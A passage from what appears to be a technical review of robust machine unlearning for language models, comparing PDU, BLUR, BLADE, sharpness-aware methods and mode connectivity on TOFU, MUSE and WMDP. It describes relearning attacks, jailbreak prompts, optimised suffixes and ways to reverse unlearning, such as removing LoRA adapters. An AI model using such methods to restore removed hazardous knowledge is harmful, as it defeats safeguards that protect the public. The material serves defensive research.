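Here $a$ is an attack, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks within the attack budget, and $\ell_a$ is the attacker's loss. For candidate weights $\theta$, $a^*(\theta)$ is the attack in $\mathcal{A}$ that minimises $\ell_a$, and $\ell_f(\theta, a^*(\theta))$ is the forget loss after that attack. The defender chooses the weights that minimise this forget loss while keeping the retain loss at or below $\varepsilon$. The limit on retain loss applies to the model as released, since the defender doesn't need to keep an attacker's copy useful.

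If the only attack in $\mathcal{A}$ is to do nothing, the problem reduces to ordinary unlearning with a cap on the retain loss. Several recent methods solve this reduced problem or a similar one, so their results show what improved treatment of utility can achieve without an attacker in the objective.

### What the attacker can do and what it wants

Versions of the game differ in what the attacker may change. Shankar and colleagues sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, a grey-box attacker also knows facts such as the architecture or the unlearning procedure, and a white-box attacker has the weights. They note that most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker, which understates the threat to a model that anyone can download.

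For a black-box attacker, $a$ is an input, such as a suffix optimised to draw out an answer. An attacker with the weights can also alter activations while the model runs, or alter the weights themselves. The defender can plan for any weight change up to a fixed length, as sharpness-aware minimisation does, or only for the changes that a fine-tuning run would produce. The second option is closer to the real threat, but it requires the defender to simulate the fine-tuning.

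The attacker's aim matters too. If it is the exact opposite of the defender's, then $\ell_a = -\ell_f$ and the game becomes a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\, \ell_f(\theta, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_r(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

The game between defender and attacker is a bilevel problem, in which the attacker minimises its own loss. It is a min-max problem in the special case where the two players' losses are opposites. In other cases, the attacker might be a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service and accidentally restores its knowledge of virology.

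A good min-max solution protects against every attacker with the same options, whatever their goal, but the defender may give up utility to block changes nobody would make. A bilevel defence concentrates on plausible attackers and can fail when the real one uses different data. It is also harder to compute. In a min-max problem with a fixed set of attacks, the defender can usually find the worst attack and take the gradient with that attack held fixed. In a bilevel problem, the gradient also depends on how the attacker's response changes with the defender's weights, which involves second derivatives for a fine-tuning attacker.

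Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, use "minimax" in a statistical sense that involves no attacker. They estimate the parameters that training on the remaining data would give, using only the trained model, the forget data and a small sample of the remaining data. For squared loss, they prove that their estimator is minimax optimal, meaning that no other estimator has a worst-case error of a smaller order. The worst case covers the ways the data could have arisen, but not later tampering with the model. They aim to correct bias and remove outliers, so they don't strictly require the result to be independent of the forget data. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee resistance to relearning.

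### Penalty, cap or priority

Utility can enter the problem as a penalty, a cap or a priority. A model with a single weight, $w$, can show the difference. Suppose $w$ is originally 0, the forget loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the retain loss is $w^2$. Forgetting is complete at $w = 1$, but utility falls as $w$ moves away from 0.

The standard objective adds the retain loss as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the developer minimises $(w-1)^2 + w^2$, whose derivative, $2(w-1) + 2w$, is zero at $w = 0.5$. In general, the minimum is at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The developer chooses $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how much damage that choice caused.

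With a cap, the developer sets the damage directly. If the retain loss may not exceed 0.04, then $w$ can be at most 0.2, and the forget loss pushes it all the way there. To find this point by gradient descent, an algorithm can use the Lagrangian

$$L(w, \lambda) = (w-1)^2 + \lambda\,(w^2 - 0.04).$$

The Lagrangian looks like a penalty, but the algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as it runs. At $w = 0.2$ the derivative with respect to $w$ is $-1.6 + 0.4\lambda$, which is zero when $\lambda = 4$. The multiplier gives the trade-off between utility and forgetting at the cap, so raising the cap by a small amount would lower the forget loss by about four times that amount.

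A primal-dual method finds $w$ and $\lambda$ together. It changes $w$ to reduce $L$, then moves $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation of the cap, never letting it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(w^2 - 0.04)\big).$$

The multiplier starts at $\lambda = 1$, where the best $w$ is 0.5 and the retain loss of 0.25 is far too high. With $\eta = 10$, the first update raises the multiplier to 3.1, which lowers $w$ to 0.24. The multiplier then rises more slowly, through 3.3 and 3.4 towards 4, while $w$ settles at 0.2.

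Two-level priority minimises one loss first, then uses the other to choose among the best solutions. If forgetting comes first here, the answer is $w = 1$ regardless of utility, because the forget loss has only one minimum. Two-level priority is more useful in a model with billions of weights, where many settings may forget equally well.

Now let an attacker move $w$ by up to 0.2 in either direction. The worst move is back towards 0, which raises the forget loss to $(w - 1.2)^2$. The defender can ignore the attack or minimise this higher loss from the start.

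| Formulation | $w$ | Retain loss | Forget loss | Forget loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Penalty, attack anticipated | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Cap of 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Cap, attack anticipated | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Forgetting first | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Under the cap, the attacker recovers the original model, which undoes all the forgetting. Anticipating the attack doesn't help, because the defender has already moved $w$ as far as the cap permits. Under the penalty, anticipating the attack makes the unlearning more robust but reduces utility.

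### PDU

PDU (primal-dual unlearning) applies the cap to language models. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, argue that a penalty asks for the wrong thing. The original model's retain loss is already low, so the developer only needs to keep it there. A penalty goes on pushing it down, which can overfit the model to the retain set and get in the way of forgetting. They instead minimise the forget loss subject to

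$$\ell_r(\theta) \le (1 + \alpha)\,\ell_r(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the original weights and $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the retain loss may rise.

Training begins with a warm-up in which the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed. After that, each batch is used for one gradient step on the weights and one step on $\lambda$. While the retain loss is under the cap, $\lambda$ shrinks, possibly to zero, and the weight updates can go mainly towards forgetting. Once the retain loss exceeds the cap, $\lambda$ grows again.

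Entesari and colleagues also write their problem as a minimum over models of a maximum over $\lambda$, but this min-max has no attacker. The maximisation only enforces the cap, because if a model violates the cap, $\lambda$ can grow without limit and make the total infinite. Their proof that the minimum and maximum can be swapped assumes losses that are convex in the model's output function. They acknowledge that the result may not strictly hold when they search over neural network weights.

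Their forget loss acts on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each token of a forget answer, it takes the highest logit, subtracts the average logit and squares the difference. With a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the loss is 9. The loss reaches zero only when all the logits are equal, which makes every token equally likely, so unlike gradient ascent it has an end point.

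On TOFU, with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, PDU raised the utility of Llama 3.2 3B slightly, from 0.660 to 0.680. Forget success, an average of three forgetting measures, reached 0.914, against 0.676 for NPO. A model retrained without those authors scored only 0.694, so PDU went well beyond the forgetting that retraining achieves. This is a possible problem because Entesari and colleagues warn that overforgetting makes later relearning easier, though they did not test relearning themselves.

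### BLUR

BLUR (Bi-Level UnleaRning, unrelated to the relearning benchmark of the same name) gives forgetting priority. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, reason that a developer who must remove private data by law can't trade some of the removal for a better model. Their lower-level problem finds the weights that minimise the forget loss, and their upper-level problem picks the ones with the lowest retain loss:

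$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \ell_r(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_f(\theta).$$

This is a bilevel problem without an opponent, since the same developer controls both levels.

They illustrate it with a forget loss of $|\theta - 1| + |\theta + 1|$, which is lowest everywhere between −1 and 1, and a retain loss of $(\theta - 2)^2$. The two-level answer is $\theta = 1$, the point in that interval nearest to 2. A weighted sum gives the same answer for every finite weight of 1 or more on the forget loss, so the example shows only that the weight must be large enough. They present it as a case that a weighted sum handles badly, because zero weight on forgetting gives $\theta = 2$ and infinite weight allows any point in the interval. For smooth losses, a weighted sum generally approaches the two-level answer as the forget weight grows, without reaching it.

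Their evidence from real training is stronger. When they ran NPO on MUSE's news articles with a fixed $\lambda$ of 1, the forget and retain gradients mostly pointed in conflicting directions, and the combined update kept switching between favouring one loss and favouring the other. BLUR removes the conflict with a projection. Writing $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the two gradients, it updates the weights along

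$$u = \gamma\, g_f + g_r - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}\, g_f.$$

The last term removes the retain gradient's component along the forget gradient. For example, let $g_f = (2, 0)$ and $g_r = (-3, 1)$. Their sum is $(-1, 1)$, and a step against it would increase the forget loss. BLUR reduces the retain gradient to $(0, 1)$ and moves against $(2\gamma, 1)$, so a small enough step always lowers the forget loss.

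Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared forget gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The proof assumes bounded losses, so it does not cover gradient ascent. It also guarantees only that training approaches a point where the forget gradient is zero. With NPO's loss, a model can reach such a point while its weights still contain the knowledge it was meant to forget.

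In tests on MUSE News, a model unlearned using BLUR with NPO's loss had a knowledge score of 29.0 on the forget set and 46.7 on the retain set. Plain NPO scored 43.9 and 37.5, so BLUR removed more of the targeted knowledge and kept more of the rest. BLUR still lost about 15% of the original model's retain score of 55.2.

### BLADE

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, combine a cap with two levels, but reverse BLUR's order. They put retention in the lower level because forgetting is destructive, and several forgetting steps in a row could do damage that a later step can't repair. Their problem is

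$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_r(\theta^*) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \theta^* \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_r(\theta).$$

If an algorithm solved the lower level exactly, the retain loss alone would nearly fix the weights and forgetting would have little to decide. In practice BLADE takes only three retain steps from wherever the weights are. It trains LoRA adapters, and each round goes as follows:

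1. Take three gradient steps on retain data to repair earlier damage.
2. Measure the forget loss, then use a fresh retain batch to find the excess $e = \ell_r - \varepsilon$.
3. Take one smaller step to reduce $\ell_f + \lambda e + \frac{\kappa}{2}\max(0, e)^2$.
4. If $e$ is positive, raise $\lambda$ by $\kappa e$. Otherwise lower it by a tenth of $\kappa |e|$.

The squared term in the third step makes this an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises large violations more heavily. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a retain loss 0.5 above the cap adds 0.05 to the multiplier, while one 0.5 below it subtracts only 0.005. The multiplier therefore rises faster than it falls. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues credit this asymmetry with preventing the repeated swings in retain loss that they saw with PDU.

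BLADE's forget loss measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. The loss for a token is zero once entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prediction at that threshold is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,800 tokens.

The comparison of BLADE with PDU and BLUR uses a composite score, the harmonic mean of utility and two measures of forgetting. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if any of the three is low. The TOFU results are for Llama 3.2 1B and the MUSE results are for Llama 2 7B.

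| Test | Retrained model | PDU | BLUR | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget 1% | 0.655 | 0.690 | 0.417 | 0.808 |
| TOFU, forget 5% | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.541 | 0.800 |
| TOFU, forget 10% | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.154 | 0.803 |
| MUSE Books | 0.739 | 0.600 | 0.742 | 0.818 |
| MUSE News | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.544 |

On TOFU, BLADE kept utility between 0.593 and 0.599, almost exactly the retrained model's level. Its composite score was better than the retrained model's because it made the forgotten answers far less likely than the retrained model, which never saw them, does. BLADE sometimes answers questions about the forgotten data with strings of meaningless tokens, so a user could tell that something had been removed.

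PDU was slightly ahead on two of the three TOFU tasks with the larger Llama 3.2 3B. It also led on MUSE News, but its score fell to 0.005 when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the forget set four times larger, and to 0.02 when they sent a second unlearning request after the first. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 under the same changes.

BLUR's results warrant some caution. On the 10% task, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured an average utility of 0.09, with large differences between runs, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues had reported 0.55 for the same task and model. The gap probably reflects differences in settings more than the two-level formulation itself.

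In single runs on MUSE Books, removing the cap lowered BLADE's composite score from 0.823 to 0.233, and training all the weights instead of LoRA adapters lowered it to 0.459. Removing the inner repair steps lowered it only to 0.819. On this benchmark, then, the cap mattered most and the bilevel structure added almost nothing.

### Fine-tuning BLADE and PDU

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tested BLADE against attacks through the input, which mostly failed. Two standard jailbreak prompts recovered about 2% to 3% of the forgotten TOFU answers, and optimised 20-token suffixes recovered at most 8% in a test of 25 questions.

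An attack on the weights, which fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch, worked much better. Across both sizes of Llama 3.2 and all three TOFU tasks, it reduced BLADE's composite score by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%. Applying these reductions to the average scores before the attack would give roughly 0.25 for BLADE and 0.30 for PDU. In the same experiments, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored between 0.15 and 0.26 without any attack, and it had barely lowered the probability of the answers it was meant to forget. One epoch of fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone most of what BLADE and PDU achieved.

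The attack data contained the test answers, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report no attack on a retrained model for comparison, so some of the recovery may be new learning. They used one random seed, and the composite score also includes utility, which the attack may have changed. The eight-point gap between BLADE and PDU is therefore weak evidence that PDU is more robust. The result still counts against both methods if the attacker has the forget data, because a leak harms the victim whether the model remembered the secret or relearned it.

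Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that BLADE moves the weights just far enough to remove traces of the forget data, with no "adversarial safety margin". They propose adding an adversary to the outer level, which would restore the term that the reduced problem leaves out, the forget loss after an attack.

### Changing the weights as little as possible

Another way to protect utility is to keep the new weights close to the old ones. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, look for the smallest weight change $\delta$ that keeps a layer's output at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from every forbidden concept:

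$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert o(x; \theta + \delta) - c_i \rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } i.$$

Here $o(x; \theta + \delta)$ is the layer's output for prompt $x$, and $c_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th forbidden concept. The objective is now to stay close to the original model, with forgetting as the constraint.

For one concept and a linear layer, a formula gives the smallest sufficient weight change without any training. This change moves the output directly away from the concept until the distance between them is $\varepsilon$. For example, if the output is 0.3 from the concept, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the layer's input vector has length 2, the output must move by 0.2, so the smallest sufficient weight change has length $0.2 / 2 = 0.1$.

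Rezkellah and Dakhmouche also tried a max-min version, which chooses a bounded weight change to resist the worst prompt. The simple constraint worked better with less computation, which suggests that solving a harder problem approximately can give a worse defence than solving an easy one well. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the simple constraint reduced the success rate of an optimised prompt attack from 11% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral 7B. In their other test, on a list of forbidden words, the max-min version barely improved on having no defence.

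Their evidence for unlearning is thin. They measured the models' perplexity on forbidden sequences before and after the change. For Llama 3 8B on the word list, it rose from 6.5 to 7.7, which means the typical probability of a forbidden token fell only from about 15% to 13%. The list includes everyday words such as "fear", "justice" and "sentence", so success would mean avoiding words more than losing knowledge. They did not test fine-tuning.

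The formulation also has a drawback when the attacker has the weights. If unlearning changes the weights by a vector $\delta$, subtracting $\delta$ restores the original model, so the smallest change that satisfies the constraint is also the shortest to reverse. The same concern applies to BLADE if a developer releases its LoRA adapters as separate files, because an attacker can switch them off to restore the original model. Merging the adapters into the weights prevents this, but an attacker can still try to recover the removed knowledge through relearning.

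### What a utility constraint secures

A cap on the retain loss limits the average error on a particular retain set at the end of training, and a looser cap gives less protection. BLADE's cap on MUSE is 3.2 times the initial retain loss. If that loss were 1, meaning the model typically gave each correct token a probability of 37%, the cap would allow the probability to fall to 4%. On MUSE Books, BLADE preserved much more than the cap required, scoring 0.64 for retained knowledge compared with 0.69 for the retrained model, but the cap alone didn't guarantee this result.

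Average loss can also fail to reflect the abilities users care about. On MUSE News, Entesari and colleagues found that PDU lowered Llama 2 7B's score for retained knowledge from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of any method they compared. For the 13B model, the score rose slightly, from 0.430 to 0.452. A developer who wants to protect a specific ability needs to include it in the constraint or test it separately.

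The cap places no limit on the forget loss after an attack. In the one-weight example, a strict cap even helped the attacker by keeping the new weight close to the old one. But if the model has a second weight, $v$, that doesn't affect the retain loss, and the forget loss is $(w + v - 1)^2$, the defender can set $v = 1$, leave $w$ at 0 and forget everything without reducing utility. An attacker who can move $(w, v)$ a distance of 0.2 can then raise the forget loss only to 0.08, and would need a distance of about 0.71 to undo all the forgetting.

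A defender can thus satisfy the same cap in ways that differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse, as long as some changes affect forgetting without affecting utility. The scope for such changes depends partly on the data. The forget and retain sets of MUSE News both come from BBC reporting and share much of their vocabulary. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains why every method they tested did comparatively poorly on MUSE News.

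## Sharpness-aware unlearning against small worst-case weight changes

Two unlearned models can have the same forget loss and utility, yet one may regain the knowledge after a much smaller change to its weights. To choose the more durable model, the defender has to know how each behaves when its weights change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) checks this during training. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2021 to make models perform better on new data, and Fan and colleagues adapted it to unlearning.

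### The objective

Fan and colleagues represent relearning as a vector $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the weights. They assume that the attacker wants the exact opposite of forgetting and can move the weights by a distance of at most $\rho$, the perturbation radius. The defender then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \rho}\, \ell_f(\theta + \delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

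This is the min-max form of the game between defender and attacker, with a penalty on lost utility instead of a cap. The attack budget is a distance in weight space rather than a number of examples or training steps.

A model with one weight shows how this changes the defender's choice. Suppose its forget loss has two valleys. At a distance $d$ from the bottom, the loss is $50d^2$ in the narrow valley and $0.1 + d^2$ in the wide one.

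| Valley | Loss at the bottom | Worst loss within 0.1 of the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wide | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Ordinary unlearning selects the narrow valley, where the forget loss is zero. If an attacker can move the weight by 0.1, the wide valley is much safer. The two valleys have the same worst-case loss when the weight can move by about 0.045, so a defender who plans for smaller changes will still choose the narrow valley.

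### From the worst change to a gradient penalty

Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so SAM approximates the forget loss near the current weights by a straight line:

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell_f(\theta).$$

The worst change under this approximation follows the gradient $\nabla \ell_f(\theta)$ for the full distance:

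$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2}.$$

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the approximation gives

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2.$$

To a first approximation, SAM minimises the forget loss plus a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. The derivative of this penalty is $\rho\,\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each gradient descent step on the sum therefore depends on the curvature of the loss, because $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move along $\mathbf{v}$.

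For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. The algorithm avoids computing it by taking an ordinary gradient at the shifted weights. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, derive why this works:

$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \nabla \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}.$$

In the narrow valley at $d = 0.01$, for example, the gradient is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. A shift of 0.1 raises it to $100 \times 0.11 = 11$. The increase of 10 is the radius (0.1) times the curvature (100). The same shift in the wide valley raises the gradient only from 0.02 to 0.22.

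The formula for $\delta^*$ is undefined where the gradient is zero, because there is no direction to follow. The gradient is zero at the bottom of both valleys, so the gradient penalty there is also zero and is the same for both. Fan and colleagues assume a non-zero gradient. This usually holds when training on small random batches, because the gradient on a single batch is rarely exactly zero.

The algebra doesn't establish their further claim that solving the problem drives $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$ towards zero and so flattens the loss. At a point where the penalised loss stops changing, $\nabla \ell_f + \rho\,\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v} = 0$, so the length of $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$ equals the length of the gradient divided by $\rho$. It can reach zero only if the gradient does, which their assumption excludes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SAM produces a flatter loss.

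### The algorithm

Each training step of SAM unlearning goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on a batch of forget data.
2. Scale this gradient to length $\rho$ and add it to the weights temporarily.
3. Compute the forget gradient again on the same batch at the shifted weights, and call it $g_f$.
4. Return to the original weights and compute the retain gradient, $g_r$, on a batch of retain data.
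5. Update the original weights by $-\eta\,(g_f + \lambda g_r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

An ordinary unlearning step needs two gradients and this one needs three, so it takes about 50% longer if all gradients cost the same.

The one-weight model shows why SAM favours wide valleys. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent from $d = 0.01$ reaches the bottom of the narrow valley in one step. SAM uses a gradient of 11 instead of 1, so it overshoots to $-0.10$ and then jumps between $0.10$ and $-0.10$ forever, with a forget loss of 0.5. In the wide valley, it ends up within about 0.001 of the bottom. A model with billions of weights has many more ways out of a narrow valley, so the same overshooting can move it into a wider one.

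### Other ways to smooth the loss

If flatness protects the model, other methods of flattening the loss should help too. Fan and colleagues tested four, each combined with NPO.

Randomised smoothing (RS) replaces the worst change with random ones. It minimises the average loss under random noise:

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{RS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)}\big[\ell_f(\theta + \delta)\big],$$

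where each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The experiments estimated this average from three random changes. A random direction among billions is unlikely to be close to the most dangerous one, so RS responds to the average curvature in all directions.

The gradient penalty (GP) minimises the approximate form of SAM directly:

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{GP}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2.$$

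Curvature regularisation (CR) penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance $\mu$ along its own direction:

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{CR}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta + \mu \mathbf{v}) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2.$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\mu = 0.1$, the gradient changes by 10 in the narrow valley and by 0.2 in the wide one. These changes stay the same however close the weight is to the bottom, whereas the gradient penalty approaches zero there.

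Weight averaging (WA) leaves the loss alone and averages models from different points in the same training run:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{WA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}} + \theta_t}{n + 1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models already in the average and $\theta_t$ is the newest model. In the 125-step WMDP runs, averaging started at step 100 and added a model every five steps. If training jumps from one side of a loss valley to the other, the average lies nearer the middle.

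### Results on WMDP

Fan and colleagues tested these methods on Zephyr-7B with the same kind of attack that had reversed NPO, using either more examples or more epochs. A model that guessed at random would score 0.75 on unlearning effectiveness (UE), and the original model scored about 0.35.

| Method | UE before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 2 epochs | 20 examples, 3 epochs | 40 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | MMLU |
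|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| NPO + RS | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| NPO + CR | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO + GP | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| NPO + WA | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

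Every variant resisted the attacks better than plain NPO, and SAM did best or tied for best in every column after an attack. After an attack of three epochs on 20 examples, UE was 0.59 for NPO + SAM and 0.37 for plain NPO. The attack had reversed about 40% of the forgetting with SAM, compared with about 95% for plain NPO. Adding SAM lowered MMLU accuracy by two points, on top of the roughly 14 points already lost with NPO. Weight averaging was nearly as good as SAM against the weakest attack and kept slightly more utility, but it lost most of its advantage over plain NPO as the attack grew stronger.

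SAM's protection depended heavily on how varied the attack data were. Three passes over 20 passages and one pass over 60 both show the model 60 passages, counting repeats. NPO + SAM kept a UE of 0.59 after the first attack but only 0.45 after the second, so the second attack undid about three-quarters of its forgetting. Repeated passages may have less effect because the model has already learned them. More varied passages also cover more of the subject, so part of the difference could be new learning.

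The benefit also varied with the unlearning method. The next table shows UE after three epochs on 20 examples.

| Method | MMLU | UE before attack | UE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| RMU + SAM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

SAM gave RMU little extra protection. It perturbed only layers 1 to 7 of 32, while the attacker could train the whole model. Fan and colleagues found that perturbing layers 1 to 7 gave more protection than perturbing only layers 5 to 7, which RMU updates. This suggests that the defender should plan for changes to all the weights an attacker can train.

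They also attacked NPO and NPO + SAM with news articles, mathematics word problems and film reviews, all unrelated to biology. After one epoch on 60 examples, NPO + SAM had a higher UE than NPO in all three cases. Flattening the forget loss therefore gave some protection against accidental relearning as well as deliberate attacks.

To check whether the loss had become flatter, they plotted the model's prediction loss on forget data as the weights moved in two random directions. Around the unlearned weights, the loss changed abruptly for NPO and more gently for all five smoothing methods. On retain data, the methods differed little. These plots fit the explanation, but a relearning attack doesn't move the weights at random, and two random directions can easily miss one in which the loss changes steeply and the model recovers the original knowledge.

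### MUSE and the choice of radius

Fan and colleagues used a radius of $\rho = 0.01$ in their main experiments and also varied it on MUSE Books. The scores in this table run from 0 to 100, and lower scores after the attack mean that less of the forgotten material returned.

| Method | Retained knowledge | Verbatim memory after attack | Forgotten knowledge after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 67.0 | 99.6 | 58.3 |
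| NPO | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.001$ | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.01$ | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| NPO + SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

A radius of 0.001 made little difference. The largest radius, 0.1, gave extra protection but reduced retained knowledge by about a third compared with $\rho = 0.01$. Fan and colleagues say that a radius of 0.1 disrupts unlearning and stops the model from forgetting effectively, but in their figures both memory scores on the forget set were zero before the attack at every radius.

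Even the best of these models regained much of what it had lost. With $\rho = 0.01$, knowledge of the forgotten books returned to 66% of the original score, compared with 78% for plain NPO. SAM helped less on MUSE News, where an attacker would recover most of the wording with or without it. Verbatim memory there rose from zero to 56.6 with NPO and to 51.5 with NPO + SAM, compared with an original score of 58.3.

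SAM did better against attacks through the prompt. Fan and colleagues searched for text that would make the model answer a question when placed before it. On WMDP, this attack greatly reduced UE for plain NPO but did not reduce it for NPO + SAM or NPO + RS. They also compared each model's output probabilities with the original model's, token by token, and found that NPO had barely changed those for the first few tokens of an answer, while the smoothed models had changed those too. Training against shifts in the weights may help because changing a layer's input can have the same effect on its output as changing its weights.

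### Averaging along a path between models

Weight averaging uses models from the same training run, whereas Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, average across separate runs. Two trained models are mode-connected if a path joins them along which every intermediate model also works well. For unlearning, the intermediate models have to keep the retained knowledge without recovering what was learned from the forget set.

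Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two unlearned models, $\phi(t)$ the model a fraction $t$ of the way along the path between them, and $L$ the ordinary prediction loss. The definition requires, for every $t$ from 0 to 1,

$$L(\mathcal{D}_r; \phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\mathcal{D}_r; \theta_1) + t\,L(\mathcal{D}_r; \theta_2),$$

$$L(\mathcal{D}_f; \phi(t)) \ge (1-t)\,L(\mathcal{D}_f; \theta_1) + t\,L(\mathcal{D}_f; \theta_2).$$

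The first line rules out a sudden loss of utility along the path, and the second a sudden return of the forgotten material. The path can be a straight line or a curve that bends towards a third set of weights, which the researchers train so that the whole curve stays good.

Cheng and Amiri took three models at equal distances along such a curve and averaged them with the two endpoints. On WMDP, the averaged model scored 21.5% on the forgotten questions, compared with 24.1% for NPO. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop is not evidence of deeper forgetting, although they count it as an improvement. In a test on the cybersecurity questions, the averaged model resisted relearning much better than plain NPO did. The attack used generic Wikipedia text, so the result is stronger evidence about accidental relearning than about an attacker with forget data.

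They attribute the robustness to a smoother loss, but in their other experiments smoothness alone was a poor predictor of a model's quality. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes produced smooth paths between models that had all unlearned badly. On one smooth path between RMU models for MUSE News, the memory and utility scores barely changed. But scores ranged all the way from −100 to 100 on a test of whether an outsider could tell that the model had been trained on the forget data.

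Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original model's weights to those of an unlearned model. The model behaved much like the original for a large part of the way and forgot sharply only near certain points. An attacker may therefore be able to restore most of the knowledge by moving the weights only part of the way back.

### Hallucinations in multimodal models

Fang and colleagues applied SAM to models that describe images. These models often hallucinate, meaning they mention objects that aren't in the image. An earlier unlearning method, EFUF, finds hallucinated phrases by automatically scoring how well text matches an image. It then applies gradient ascent to those phrases and ordinary training to accurate phrases and descriptions.

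Fang and colleagues' method, SARE, keeps EFUF's data and losses but computes the gradient for hallucinated phrases at SAM's shifted weights. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. One attack fine-tuned the model on 140 examples of the data that had caused hallucinations, and the other trained LoRA adapters on about 10,000 ordinary training examples.

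| Model | Method | Before attack | After 140 relearning examples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
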